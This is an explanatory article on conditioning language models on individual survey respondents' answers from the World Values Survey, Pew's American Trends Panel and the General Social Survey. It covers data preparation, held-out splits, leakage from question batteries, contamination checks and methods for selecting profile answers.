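# Conditioning language models on individual survey respondents' answers

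## What it means to condition a model on one respondent's answers

Conditioning a language model on a survey respondent means giving the model some of one real person's survey answers as text, then testing whether it can predict the rest. A language model predicts text, and its input changes the probabilities it assigns to the words that may follow. If the input describes a devout 61-year-old woman who trusts strangers, the model assigns different probabilities to the options of the next survey question than it would for a sceptical 25-year-old man. Survey archives contain respondents' actual answers, so researchers can test whether conditioning brings these probabilities closer to what each person answered.

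Conditioning a model on one respondent's answers uses survey microdata, which has one row per respondent. A newspaper might report that 62% of respondents agree with a statement, while microdata also shows which respondents agreed and how they answered other questions. RDocumentation's *gss_2024*, the manual page for an extract from one American survey, describes a table of 3,309 rows and 27 columns. Some columns hold weights instead of answers. Weights are numbers that correct for groups the sample over-represents or misses.

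The World Values Survey is one of three surveys that recur throughout this literature. Since 1981 it has covered over 450,000 people in 120 countries, on subjects including trust, national identity, immigration and gender equality (Policy Institute at King's, *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*). Its eighth wave began in January 2024 (Center for Political Studies, *WVS World Values Survey*). The core questionnaire for that wave has more than 200 questions (*Tracking the Pulse of the People*, which describes the South African edition), so one respondent's row of answers can contain a lot of information about that person.

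The American Trends Panel is a group of randomly selected US adults who take surveys repeatedly. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* describes it as nationally representative. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 9,750 of the 11,184 panelists sampled for a wave in May and June 2026 responded. The cumulative response rate, which also accounts for people who declined to join or later dropped out, was 3%.

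The General Social Survey covers American adults' attitudes, behaviour and circumstances. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run it since 1972, almost every year until 1994 and every second year since. NORC normally interviews new people each time, whereas Pew returns to the same ones.

### One row, split in two

Halina is an invented respondent. No survey contains her row, and her questions only loosely follow the World Values Survey.

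| Part of the row | Question | Halina's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic fact | Sex | Woman |
| Demographic fact | Age | 61 |
| Demographic fact | Country | Poland |
| Demographic fact | Education | Secondary school |
| Value answer | How important is religion in your life? | Very important |
| Value answer | Can most people be trusted? | Yes, most people can |
| Value answer | How has immigration affected your country's development? | Quite well |
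| Value answer | Do men make better political leaders than women? | Disagree |
| Value answer | How much confidence do you have in the government? | Not very much |
| Held-out question | When jobs are scarce, should employers put citizens before immigrants? | Disagree |

The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is her response vector, meaning all the answers one respondent gave, in a fixed order of questions. The fixed order lets a program compare her answers with anyone else's question by question. An experimenter splits the vector into profile answers, which the model receives, and held-out answers, which it must predict. Here the profile answers are some or all of the first nine entries, and the only held-out answer is the last. A real respondent's row of survey data, when used as the starting material for a profile, is called a persona seed.

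Demographic conditioning gives the model only attributes such as Halina's sex, age, country and education. Value conditioning gives it her answers to questions about values and opinions. An experimenter can also combine the two. In each case, the model assigns a conditional probability, P(answer | profile), to each option of the held-out question. Under demographic conditioning, every Polish woman of 61 with a secondary education has the same profile, so the model cannot tell them apart. Five value questions with four options each allow 4⁵ = 1,024 different profiles. Somebody who knew only Halina's demographics might well guess that she would put citizens first, but her view of immigration suggests that she would not.

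### Shares, subgroup shares and single rows

Researchers use the same prompts for three different prediction tasks, and a good result on one can pass for a good result on another.

Predicting a population's answer shares means estimating what percentage of a population, such as all Polish adults, would choose each option. The model doesn't have to get any particular row right, and errors about individuals may cancel out. Predicting a subgroup's shares means estimating the same percentages within a smaller group, such as women over 60 or people without a degree. For this, the model must get the differences between groups right. Predicting one named row means stating what Halina answered. The published files are anonymous, so "named" only means that the experimenter has picked out a particular row.

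The confusion comes from the usual procedure, which *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes. The researcher prompts the model with many personas, treats each reply as one draw from the answers such a person might give, and combines the replies into a percentage. This produces thousands of individual predictions, but researchers can easily report the percentage without ever checking them.

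An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Ten people answer Halina's held-out question. Halina is person 1, and persons 1 to 5 are over 60. A stands for agree, D for disagree and N for neither.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | D | A | A | A | N | A | A | D | D | N |
| Prediction | A | D | A | N | A | A | D | A | D | N |

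In the real answers, five people agree, three disagree and two say neither, and the predictions have the same totals. The totals also match within each age group, with three, one and one among the over-60s and two, two and one among the rest. The model is therefore perfect on both share tasks. But it is right about only four of the ten people (persons 3, 6, 9 and 10), and it is wrong about Halina. Its individual accuracy, the share of individual held-out answers it predicts exactly, is 40%.

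Suppose the correct shares for a question's three answers are 50%, 30% and 20%, and "agree" is the most common answer. A model that draws each answer at random from these shares will on average be right with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A rule that always predicts "agree" will be right half the time, even though its predicted shares are 100%, 0% and 0%. So tuning a method to predict individual answers can make it worse at predicting shares, and vice versa. Predicting every individual answer correctly would make every share correct too, but a model can match the shares perfectly and still get individual answers wrong.

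Real models show the same pattern. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographics of real respondents and scored populations, subgroups and individuals separately. They compared predicted and real shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 1. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a divergence of 0.011 when asked for a probability for every option. Its most probable option matched 58.3% of individual answers, compared with 58.9% for a demographic lookup, which predicts the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the World Values Survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predicted shares were also fairly close to the real ones, with a divergence of 0.037, but its individual accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 38.8% for the lookup. The models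 received none of the respondents' answers to value questions, so the experiment tested demographic conditioning and not how much a person's other answers would help.

The form of the request also affects the shares. The same four models came much closer to the human shares when they stated a distribution than when they gave one answer per simulated person. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that a model further trained to follow instructions gave the same answer in all 200 calls, though it could describe the correct 70–30 split in a single call.

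Accuracy also needs to be checked separately for subgroups. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites work by Wang on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. That is a large gain from one fact, but it varied a lot between questions, and a correlation of 0.52 still leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained.

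### From silicon samples to a person's own answers

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) credits the prompt-based approach to Argyle and colleagues (2023). Argyle's team turned each participant's record in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, into a short first-person backstory. They gave the backstory to GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, and recorded the probability it assigned to a vote for the Republican or the Democratic candidate. The simulated participants formed a "silicon sample". For 2012, GPT-3's average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney was 0.391, compared with 0.404 among the human participants. For Donald Trump in 2020, it was 0.472, compared with 0.412.

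These backstories included party, ideology and church attendance as well as race, gender and age, so they are only partly demographic, though people often describe them that way. Individual respondents' predicted votes matched their reported votes for most groups, but much of a person's vote can be predicted from their party alone. The match was poor for independents with no party leaning.

Another experiment by the same team came closer to value conditioning. They gave GPT-3 a participant's answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth. They then compared how strongly pairs of answers were associated in the simulated and human data, and found a mean difference of 0.026 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Although each prediction was based on one person's answers, this comparison measured patterns across the whole sample. The team said they did not expect the simulated answers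 to match each individual's in this experiment, and did not test whether they matched.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, then built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 American Trends Panel polls. They started from microdata but reduced it to shares. If F(h, q) is person h's answer to question q and w_h is that person's survey weight, the human distribution for the question is

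D(q) = Σ w_h F(h, q),

summed over all respondents, or over the members of one of 60 demographic groups. Once the sum is done, nothing in it distinguishes Halina from anyone else in her group. The team compared these distributions with the answer probabilities of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On most topics the models differed from the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group brought it somewhat closer to that group, but the improvement was modest. All nine models are long out of date and their scores are now history. The dataset had a longer life, partly because the individual answers behind the shares were still there to use.

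Researchers soon returned to individual respondents' answers, and the goal became to predict a particular person's held-out answers. Kim and Lee (first posted in May 2023) trained a model on 68,846 General Social Survey respondents and 3,699 questions, representing each respondent by a list of numbers learned from that person's answers. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, put people's past opinions into the prompt after finding that Pew respondents with identical demographics often disagreed. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, did something similar with individual respondents' answers to the World Values Survey.

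### Why researchers do this

One reason to condition a model on one respondent's answers is to build value profiles based on real people. A writer who invents a persona from published percentages has to guess which opinions go together. Suppose 60% of a country call religion very important and 40% approve of immigration. The share who do both could be anywhere from 0% to 40% of the population, so the percentages don't show whether people like Halina are common or non-existent. Microdata records the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of answers occurs in the same person, so a profile made from a real row starts with a combination that somebody held. The most ambitious projects try to reproduce whole people. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) mentions one that built simulated counterparts of 1,052 Americans and scored them on held-out General Social Survey questions.

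Surveys can also be used to test personalised models, which are meant to adapt to one user. In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether a model has correctly inferred what a person would think about a new matter, because nobody has recorded the person's answer, whereas a survey does record it. *Aplaud* (2026) defines the task as predicting one person's answers to unseen questions from their answers to an earlier set. The test is narrow, since questionnaire answers are not a close measure of what people want from an assistant, but the correct answers are fixed before the model makes its predictions.

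The oldest reason to condition a model on one respondent's answers is to fill gaps in surveys. Kim and Lee distinguish three kinds of gap: questions a respondent skipped, questions the survey did not ask in certain years, and questions it has never asked. They scored their model by the chance that it would rank a random positive answer above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. It reached 0.868 for skipped questions and 0.862 for missing years, but 0.701 for questions with no answers in its training data. An older statistical method that uses only the pattern of answers, without a language model, reached 0.856 for skipped questions. The other answers evidently contain most of the information needed to fill in skipped ones, and the language model helps mainly where a question has few answers or none.

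Some firms want to go further and replace respondents. *Aplaud* lists YouGov and Kantar among the organisations that now sell synthetic survey answers, and reports that Qualtrics, a survey software company, presents them as substitutes for human ones. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) argues for a more cautious approach. Researchers still interview a random sample, compare the predictions with those people's answers, and correct the overall estimate by the error they find. If a model's predictions are all too high by the same amount, the correction removes the excess. Predictions help when they rise and fall with the real answers from one person to the next, so the ten predictions in the table above would add almost nothing, even though their shares are perfect.

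## Preparing the survey data and choosing the held-out answers

Before a model can predict Halina's answers, a researcher has to pick a survey, turn its numeric codes into words, and decide which answers to hide. Each of these choices can change the measured accuracy even if the model stays the same.

### What each survey offers

*WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) reports 94,728 participants in 64 countries or territories in Wave 7 of the World Values Survey. Interviewers asked them all the same 290 questions, 259 about values and opinions and 31 about demographic and economic circumstances.

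Pew Research Center's surveys are shorter, but a researcher can join each respondent's answers across them. Pew's *The American Trends Panel* describes a panel of roughly 10,000 people, with one or two surveys a month. Every file has a QKEY column that identifies the respondent across waves, according to Pew's *Codebook and Instructions for Working with American Trends Panel Data* (2018). The public files listed in Pew's *American Trends Panel Datasets* run from March 2014 to February 2025, so one person's combined answers can cover guns, religion, climate and online dating.

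| | World Values Survey, Wave 7 | American Trends Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 290, plus regional modules | A few topics per wave, more if waves are joined |
| Places | 64 countries or territories | United States |
| Dates | 2017–2022 | 2014 onwards |
| Same person in several waves | No | Yes, through QKEY |

Joining waves leaves fewer respondents, because many Pew Research Center surveys go to only part of the panel. If Pew drew 5,000 of 10,000 panelists independently for each of five waves, only about 312 people would receive all five (10,000 × 0.5⁵), and some of those would not reply. Answering many surveys might also change how people answer, though Pew reports that most studies found no serious effect on the data.

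### Missing answers and skipped questions

Survey files consist mostly of numbers, with labels that explain them. Pew Research Center recommends opening its files in SPSS or R, because converting them directly to a format such as CSV with other tools may erase the labels. Without the labels, a researcher has to use the codebook to work out what each number means.

Missing answers also have codes, which vary between columns. In several of Pew's demographic columns, 9 means "don't know" or refused. In the income column, it means a family income of $150,000 or more, so deleting every 9 would remove the richest respondents. The codebook is also inconsistent in places. For example, its labels give independents who lean to neither party the code 3, but its recoding instructions give them 9. Counting the codes in the file is a useful check before relying on any list of them.

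In the World Values Survey, −1 means "don't know" and −2 means no answer. Zhao and colleagues treat both as missing. This is simple, but "don't know" is a kind of reply, and excluding it limits the test to people who took a position. A researcher can keep it as an answer if the model can choose it too. When a respondent gives no answer to a held-out question, there is nothing to compare with the prediction, so that question should be left out of the respondent's total rather than counted as an error.

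Other blanks occur because Pew didn't ask that respondent the question. Pew asks which party somebody leans towards only if the person has not already chosen the Republicans or the Democrats, and it asks only Christians whether they are born-again or evangelical. If religion is the held-out answer and the profile includes "I am not a born-again Christian", the model can infer that the person is probably a Christian because Pew asked the question at all. Computed columns can reveal even more. Pew derives a three-step income column from the nine-step one, so a profile containing the finer version reveals the coarser one exactly. Zhao and colleagues drop questions that depend on other questions, mainly because a reader can't understand them alone, but the rule also removes this sort of leak.

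Some codes also need reordering. One set in the World Values Survey runs "better off", "worse off", "about the same", which would put "worse off" in the middle of a scale. Zhao and colleagues reorder such answers before treating the codes as a scale.

### When survey weights matter

A weight describes a respondent's place in the sample and not the respondent's opinions, so it doesn't belong in the profile. It matters when a researcher averages over people. If a_i is the individual accuracy for person i and w_i is that person's weight, then

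weighted accuracy = Σ w_i a_i / Σ w_i.

Suppose 60% of a sample are graduates, and a model correctly predicts 70% of graduates' answers and 60% of everyone else's. Its unweighted average accuracy across the sample is 66%. If only 35% of the population are graduates, the average weighted to match the population is 63.5%.

Joining Pew waves complicates weighting because Pew Research Center, with a few exceptions, provides weights only for single waves. Someone who answered five waves has five weights, and none of them corrects for differences between people who answered all five and people who didn't. A researcher can report accuracy for the people in the joined file, but shouldn't present it as accuracy for American adults.

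Pooling countries has a similar effect. Wave 7 has about 1,480 participants per country on average, so people from small countries make up a much larger share of the file than of the world's population. Sampling procedures also differ between countries, as Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues (2020) note in *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2020) Cross-National Data-Set*. Reporting each country separately avoids most of the problem.

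### Sharing seeds and sending rows to a company's model

People can download the World Values Survey's files after they fill in a form and accept four conditions. They must use the data for non-profit purposes, send the survey's association a citation of each publication, include a proper reference, and not redistribute the data files.

The ban on redistribution makes it hard to share persona seeds, because publishing 800 of them as sentences comes close to publishing part of the file. The conditions refer only to "the data files themselves", so it is unclear whether they cover a rewritten selection. Practices vary. Zhao and colleagues, for example, share their converted dataset publicly on GitHub. It is safer to publish the conversion code, the respondents' identifiers and the list of held-out questions, so that anyone who has downloaded the official file can rebuild the same seeds.

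Anyone with the survey file could match a long profile to its row, even if the identifier were deleted. Jiang and colleagues calculate that their 253 questions allow about 10¹³⁹ combinations of answers, so two people will almost never give the same answers to 200 of them.

Sending rows to a commercial model raises a separate problem, because the rows leave the researcher's computer and may stay on the company's. A university project is still non-profit if it pays a company for predictions, but none of the four conditions directly covers the transfer of data. Jiang and colleagues tested closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic and state that their use of the data complies with the licence, but this is their own interpretation, not a ruling by the survey. Running an open-weight model locally avoids the transfer. Otherwise, a researcher can send only the necessary columns, choose a service that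 neither keeps prompts nor trains on them, and ask the survey's association if in doubt. A firm that sold synthetic respondents made from these rows would breach the non-profit condition whichever model it used.

Under Pew Research Center's *Terms of Use* (2018), users may publish excerpts of its ordinary survey datasets but not whole files, and they may not try to identify respondents. The American Trends Panel files have separate terms, which a researcher needs to read before sharing panel seeds.

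To protect privacy, Pew Research Center gives age in four bands and leaves out ZIP codes, so an American counterpart of Halina, who is 61, would be listed as "50–64". Pew also uses statistical techniques to protect people with rare characteristics, and refers readers to guidance on data swapping, which means exchanging values between records. If Pew has swapped values in a given file, an unusual combination of traits in it may not belong to any real person. This slightly weakens the argument that a seed from microdata always has a real combination of traits, though swapping probably affects few rows.

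### How IndieValueCatalog turned answers into statements

Jiang and colleagues converted Wave 7 into a dataset called IndieValueCatalog, which covers 93,279 people. The original questions come in several formats, including lists of options and scales from 1 to 10. The team rewrote each question and its options as first-person statements. For example, a question about how secure people feel these days, with four answers from "very secure" to "not at all secure", became four statements, the first of which is "I feel very secure these days". A respondent's answer corresponds to one of the four statements.

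They made two versions. The refined version keeps degrees of opinion and has 929 statements for 253 questions, or 3.67 per question. The polar version merges answers on the same side, so that "agree strongly" and "agree" both become "agree", but keeps neutral answers separate. It has 567 statements, or 2.24 per question. For attendance at religious services, the refined version has seven options and the polar version has three. The refined version would distinguish Halina's "not very much" confidence in the government from "none at all", while the polar version would merge them.

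Even the refined version loses some information, because the team reduced long rating scales to four options. They argue that a ten-point scale would mostly add noise. The test is also easier with polar statements, where picking at random is right 45.4% of the time, compared with 27.9% for refined ones, so an accuracy of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

Another 31 questions became demographic statements, such as "I am an immigrant to this country". Keeping these separate from the value statements lets an experimenter condition a model on either set or both. Respondents gave 242 valid answers to the value questions on average, so about 4% are missing.

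For testing, the team set aside 800 people with a balanced mix of demographics and divided the questions in three ways. Each split holds out 39 questions, three from each of 13 topics, and draws a profile of 50 to 200 statements from the other 214. The model receives the profile and the options for all the held-out questions, then chooses one statement per question. The score is the average over the three splits and the 800 people.

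Using three splits makes the result depend less on a lucky choice of questions, but the splits overlap a little. Economic values, science and technology, and the postmaterialist index (questions about which national goals should come first) have only six questions each. The first two splits use all of these, so the third reuses the ones from the first. The three splits therefore contain 108 different questions, nine of which count twice, for a total of 117.

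### WorldValuesBench asks a different question of the same data

Zhao and colleagues used the same wave to build WorldValuesBench. Each example pairs a person's demographic attributes with one value question, and the correct output is that person's rating. The dataset has 42 demographic questions, 239 value questions and 21,492,393 examples. The paper's text reports 93,728 people after cleaning, but its table of splits adds up to 93,278. The table's total is more likely to be right, since it is only one below Jiang and colleagues' count.

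The WorldValuesBench profiles contain no answers to other value questions, so the benchmark tests demographic conditioning, whereas IndieValueCatalog can also test value conditioning. This difference also affects how the data are split. Zhao and colleagues split the WorldValuesBench respondents into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, so a trained model is tested on new people but familiar questions. Jiang and colleagues also split the questions, so the model is given some of each test respondent's answers while others are held out.

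The team's own experiment compared distributions rather than individuals. They took 36 questions and formed groups by continent, urban or rural residence, and education. Up to 48 groups were possible, and 46 had enough people to supply five answers per question, which made 8,280 examples. They rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1 and measured the Wasserstein distance,

W₁(U, V) = ∫₀¹ |U(x) − V(x)| dx,

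where U(x) and V(x) are the shares of human and model answers at or below x. It is the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every person chose 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always chose 2 would have a distance of 0.11, while one that always chose 10 would have a distance of 1.

GPT-3.5 Turbo came within 0.2 of the human distribution on 75% of questions, and Mixtral-8x7B on 72.2%. Two smaller models, Vicuna and Alpaca, did so on only 25% and 11.1%, and did worse than a rule that gives every rating equal probability. Adding demographic attributes improved the two larger models' results and worsened the smaller ones'. All four models are obsolete, so the figures are of historical interest.

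### Similar questions can give away the answer

Surveys often ask questions in batteries, which are sets of items that share wording and an answer scale. A battery might ask how far somebody trusts neighbours, strangers, people of another religion and people of another nationality. Suppose that 90 out of 200 people trust both people of another religion and people of another nationality, 90 trust neither, and 20 trust only one of the two. If one answer is in the profile and the other is held out, a program can predict the held-out answer correctly for 180 people by copying the one in the profile, without any understanding of their values.

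A random split usually leaves other items from the held-out question's battery in the profile. For example, suppose a survey has 253 questions and the held-out question belongs to a battery of six. A profile of 200 questions chosen at random from the other 252 has a 99.97% chance of including at least one of the remaining five items. With a profile of 50 questions, the chance is still 67%.

IndieValueCatalog has this weakness, although its held-out questions are not random. Each split holds out three consecutive questions from each topic, but neighbouring questions can stay in the profile. One split holds out how often people attend religious services but leaves nine other questions about religion in the profile. Jiang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with answers from only one topic at a time. With nine answers about religion, it correctly predicted 75.9% of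 the held-out religious answers. With 18 answers about security, it predicted 33.9%, slightly worse than the 37.2% it reached with no profile.

That gap doesn't prove that GPT-4o was copying, because religious beliefs tend to be related, and a person who understood Halina's faith would also use it to predict how often she goes to church. Answers from the same topic don't always help, either. With three answers about economic values, GPT-4o correctly predicted 46.7% of the held-out economic answers, compared with 58.3% with no profile. On the postmaterialist index, the figures were 33.0% and 34.7%. The section after next covers tests of whether a model merely matches similar questions.

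### Whole topics, later waves and a similarity filter

A whole-topic split holds out every question on a subject and builds the profile from questions on other subjects. This removes most battery items and tests whether a model can apply what it has inferred about a person to a new subject. It is harder than a random split, sometimes unrealistically so, because someone filling in a skipped question would normally have the neighbouring answers.

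However, topic labels are an imperfect guide to similarity. The World Values Survey places its question about giving citizens priority for scarce jobs under social values, and its question about immigrants' effect on development under migration. If an experimenter held out all the social values questions, Halina's answer about immigrants' effect on development would stay in her profile and give the model a strong hint about her held-out answer on jobs.

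A split by time uses a respondent's earlier answers as the profile and later ones as the test. It comes closest to the practical task of predicting what somebody will say next, and it allows for real changes of mind. Pew's panel suits this split well because QKEY identifies the same person in the earlier and later waves. The results apply only to people who stayed in the panel.

Using a person's earlier answers as the profile and holding out later ones can create two problems. First, the same question may appear in both waves. Pew surveyed its panel on gender and leadership in 2018 and again in 2023. If a question was repeated, the profile may include the person's earlier answer to it, and predicting the later answer then mainly measures how stable the opinion is. Second, Pew fills the demographic columns from each panelist's most recent answers to demographic questions. A party affiliation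 taken from the later file may postdate the answers in the profile, so the demographics should come from the earlier file. The World Values Survey interviews different people in each wave, so a split by time can test predictions for a new sample but not for the same individuals later.

A similarity filter works with any of these splits. It removes profile questions that are too close to a held-out question. The following rule is an example, and its thresholds are judgement calls:

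1. Remove every profile question from the same battery, every question linked to the held-out one by a skip pattern, and every column computed from the same answer.
2. Turn the wording of each remaining question into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, which gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Remove questions whose cosine similarity to the held-out question is above 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.
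3. Among people outside the test group, measure how strongly the answers to each pair of questions go together. Remove pairs with a Cramér's V above 0.6.

Cramér's V is √(χ² / (n(k − 1))), where n is the number of people, k is the number of answer options in the question with fewer options, and χ² measures how far the table of paired answers is from what we would expect if the answers were independent. V ranges from 0 to 1. The two trust questions above have a V of 0.8, so step 3 would separate them even if steps 1 and 2 had missed them.

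Step 3 is the most debatable, because strong associations between differently worded questions are part of what a value profile is meant to capture. If the filter removes all of them, accuracy may be low only because the evidence is gone, so it makes sense to report accuracy after steps 1 and 2, and again after step 3. If accuracy collapses after step 1, the model was relying on near-duplicates, but if it falls only at step 3, the model may have been using real connections between opinions.

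### When the model has already seen the survey

A careful split keeps the held-out answer out of the prompt, but the model may have been trained on it. This is called contamination, and it can come from published results, such as the percentage of Poles who trust strangers, or from individual rows of the survey data.

Published results are the much more likely source. Newspapers and research reports repeat them, often with breakdowns by age, sex and education. These results can improve predicted shares and make demographic conditioning look better than it would on a new question. They don't show what Halina answered when other Polish women her age disagreed with her, but memorised rows could. The official World Values Survey file requires a registration form, which probably keeps out most web crawlers, but the converted WorldValuesBench data has been on GitHub for years.

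The cleanest check for contamination is to use answers collected after the model's training data ends, since the model can't have seen them. Wave 7 ended in 2022, too early to be safe for any current model. Later waves are better, but researchers have to confirm the particular model's training cutoff, and companies sometimes update a model under the same name. Lower accuracy on new waves than on old ones suggests contamination, but opinions may also have changed, so researchers should test a baseline such as the demographic lookup on the same two sets of questions. If the lookup's accuracy falls equally, contamination is a less likely explanation.

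For older data, a researcher can test whether the model has memorised the survey. One test is to ask for a question's published percentages without giving a profile. General knowledge could explain a rough match, but exact matches to the decimal on several obscure questions would be hard to explain that way. To test for memorised rows, the researcher can supply the beginning of a row in the file's original numeric format, ask for the rest, and compare the result with a nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies the answers of the most similar real respondents. The researcher can also add the respondent's identifier to a profile that already states the country. The identifier is an arbitrary number that carries almost no information about values beyond any country code it contains, so a gain in accuracy would suggest memorised rows.

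A model can pass these tests and still be contaminated, because it may have learned something from a row it can't recite. Rewording the questions and shuffling the answer options makes recall harder, but it can also lower the accuracy of a model that has memorised nothing. Answers collected after the training cutoff are stronger evidence, even if there are fewer of them.

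## Selecting and wording the answers the model sees

After setting aside the held-out answers and filtering out near-duplicates, a researcher still has most of the respondent's answers and must decide which to show the model, how many, and in what form.

### Four ways to choose

Random selection is the simplest method. It needs no information about the held-out question, so one profile can serve for every prediction. But short random profiles usually contain no relevant questions. If, for example, 10 of 250 available questions are relevant to the held-out one, five random picks will include at least one of the ten only 19% of the time, whereas 50 picks will do so 90% of the time.

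Embedding similarity, which the filter in the previous section uses to remove questions, can also be used to select them. A program ranks the available questions by how close their wording is to that of the held-out question and keeps the top few. This requires only the text of the questions, so it works even for a question nobody has answered yet. But questions with similar wording don't always have related answers, and the closest ones are often from the same battery. If the filter hasn't already removed those, this method will select them.

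Selection by statistical association uses other respondents' answers to find the questions whose answers have the highest correlation or Cramér's V with answers to the held-out question. It can find useful questions whose wording has nothing in common with the held-out question. As with the filter, the test group has to stay out of the calculation, or the held-out answers will influence which answers go into the profile.

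The last method is to give a language model the question texts and ask which ones would be most useful. Like embedding similarity, it needs no human answers.

The methods can give different results even for a row as short as Halina's. The numbers below are invented, and the held-out question is again whether employers should put citizens before immigrants when jobs are scarce.

| Profile question | Similarity of wording | Association of answers |
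|---|---|---|
| Immigration's effect on development | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Confidence in the government | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Men as better political leaders | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Whether most people can be trusted | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Importance of religion | 0.14 | 0.12 |

When there is room for two answers, both methods choose her view of immigration. The similarity method then adds her low confidence in the government, which is almost no help in predicting the held-out answer. The association method adds her view of men as leaders, perhaps because people who would rank one group above another in politics tend to do so in hiring too.

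### A comparison of selection methods

In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) compared six selection methods on four surveys: the American and German parts of the World Values Survey, the General Social Survey, and its German counterpart. Each survey has 1,528 to 5,246 respondents and 207 to 582 variables. They held out twenty questions per survey, and each method chose five profile answers for each held-out question. Six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, then predicted every respondent's answer.

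Two of the methods were statistical. One took the five variables most correlated with the target, and the other took the five that contributed most to a random forest, which makes predictions by combining many decision trees. A third method used embedding similarity. A fourth took the five questions on which people's answers varied most, whatever the target was. The remaining two used the language model to choose the questions. In one, it named five from the full list, and in the other, it scored each question separately from 0 to 100.

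The team suspected that the benefit of a profile depends on how much people disagree, so half the held-out questions had very little variation in their answers and half had a lot. For questions with unordered answers they measured variation by normalised entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n,

where pᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i and n is the number of options. It is 0 if everybody gives the same answer and 1 if the answers divide evenly. A yes/no question with a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47.

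Entropy ignores the order of the answers, which matters on a scale. If half the respondents strongly agree and half strongly disagree, the entropy is the same as if half merely agree and half merely disagree. For ordered answers the team therefore used a measure called dissention,

Dis = −Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |Xᵢ − μ| / d),

where Xᵢ is the position of answer i on the scale, μ is the average position and d is the distance between the two ends. On a five-point scale, the first group scores 1 and the second 0.42. The held-out questions ranged from whether Germans would object to unmarried couples as neighbours, with an entropy of 0.06, to whether Americans attribute Black–white inequality mainly to discrimination, with an entropy above 0.99.

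Fröhling and colleagues scored the methods by pooling the individual predictions into shares and comparing these with the human shares. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence used in the first section. On average, all six kinds of profile brought the models closer to the human shares than no profile did. Models with profiles did better on questions that divided people than on those where nearly everyone agreed. Models without profiles showed the reverse pattern.

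The result without profiles follows largely from arithmetic. The prompt asked for the most likely answer and, without a profile, was identical for every respondent. A model that always gives the most common answer has a distance of 0.16 from a 95–5 split but 0.56 from a 50–50 split. Profiles give the model a reason to vary its answers, which helps when people differ. When people hardly differ, profiles can push the model towards an answer that almost nobody gives. The team noticed signs of this in the breakdown by survey, where statistically chosen answers seemed to move models away from a default that had been about right. Exceptions included the German general survey, where Qwen models did better on the low-variation questions under three of the six methods.

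Correlation was the best selection method. Both statistical methods beat both methods in which a model chose the questions, and asking the model to name five questions beat asking it to score them one by one. The ranking held across the two model families and the four surveys, and the gaps were widest on questions that divided people. The team had expected the model's choices to work better, on the theory that a model might pick the facts it could use best.

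The models may have chosen poorly partly because they were so inconsistent. The team repeated each selection 100 times, or 30 times for the two largest models, and shuffled the questions between runs. The most frequently chosen question appeared in only about 15% of runs for the smallest models and 57% for Llama 3.3 70B. The importance scores were also unstable, and agreement between runs ranged from 0.25 to 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Since the Llama models became more consistent with size, a current frontier model might choose better than any of these six, the newest of which came out in April 2025.

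The experiment scored only shares, so it is less clear how far the advantage of choosing answers that correlate with the target carries over to predicting individuals, though it would be surprising if such answers made individual predictions worse. As the team acknowledges, it also didn't compare the chosen answers with five random ones or with the whole row, so the experiment can't show how much selection improves on not selecting.

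Another concern is questions from the same battery as a held-out question. The team removed duplicates of the held-out questions and didn't use one held-out question in the profile for another, but they don't report removing whole batteries. For instance, two of the American targets ask whether good manners and independence are especially important qualities for children to learn. Questions about other qualities on the same list were presumably still available, and correlation is very good at finding such related questions. Correlation's lead might shrink under a stricter filter.

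The best method requires human answers to the target question, which are often what a simulation is meant to supply. If a survey has asked the question before, or a small pilot sample has answered it, the researcher can measure correlations. If no such data exist, Fröhling and colleagues suggest using data on a similar question. Without data on either question, the remaining options are embedding similarity and a model's own choice.

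### How many answers

That comparison set the profile length at five answers and did not establish that five is the best number. Hwang and colleagues found that three well-chosen opinions can do about as well as a much longer mixed profile, while Jiang and colleagues found gains between 50 and 200 statements. Both results could hold, because three relevant answers may contain most of the information in a hundred arbitrary ones.

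Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how accuracy on one Pew survey changes with the number of answers the model is given. They trained a model for the task and chose each person's answers at random. Accuracy was 52.0% with no answers, 53.9% with one, 58.0% with four, 60.0% with eight, 61.4% with 16 and 62.3% with 32. The first eight answers contributed more than three quarters of the total gain.

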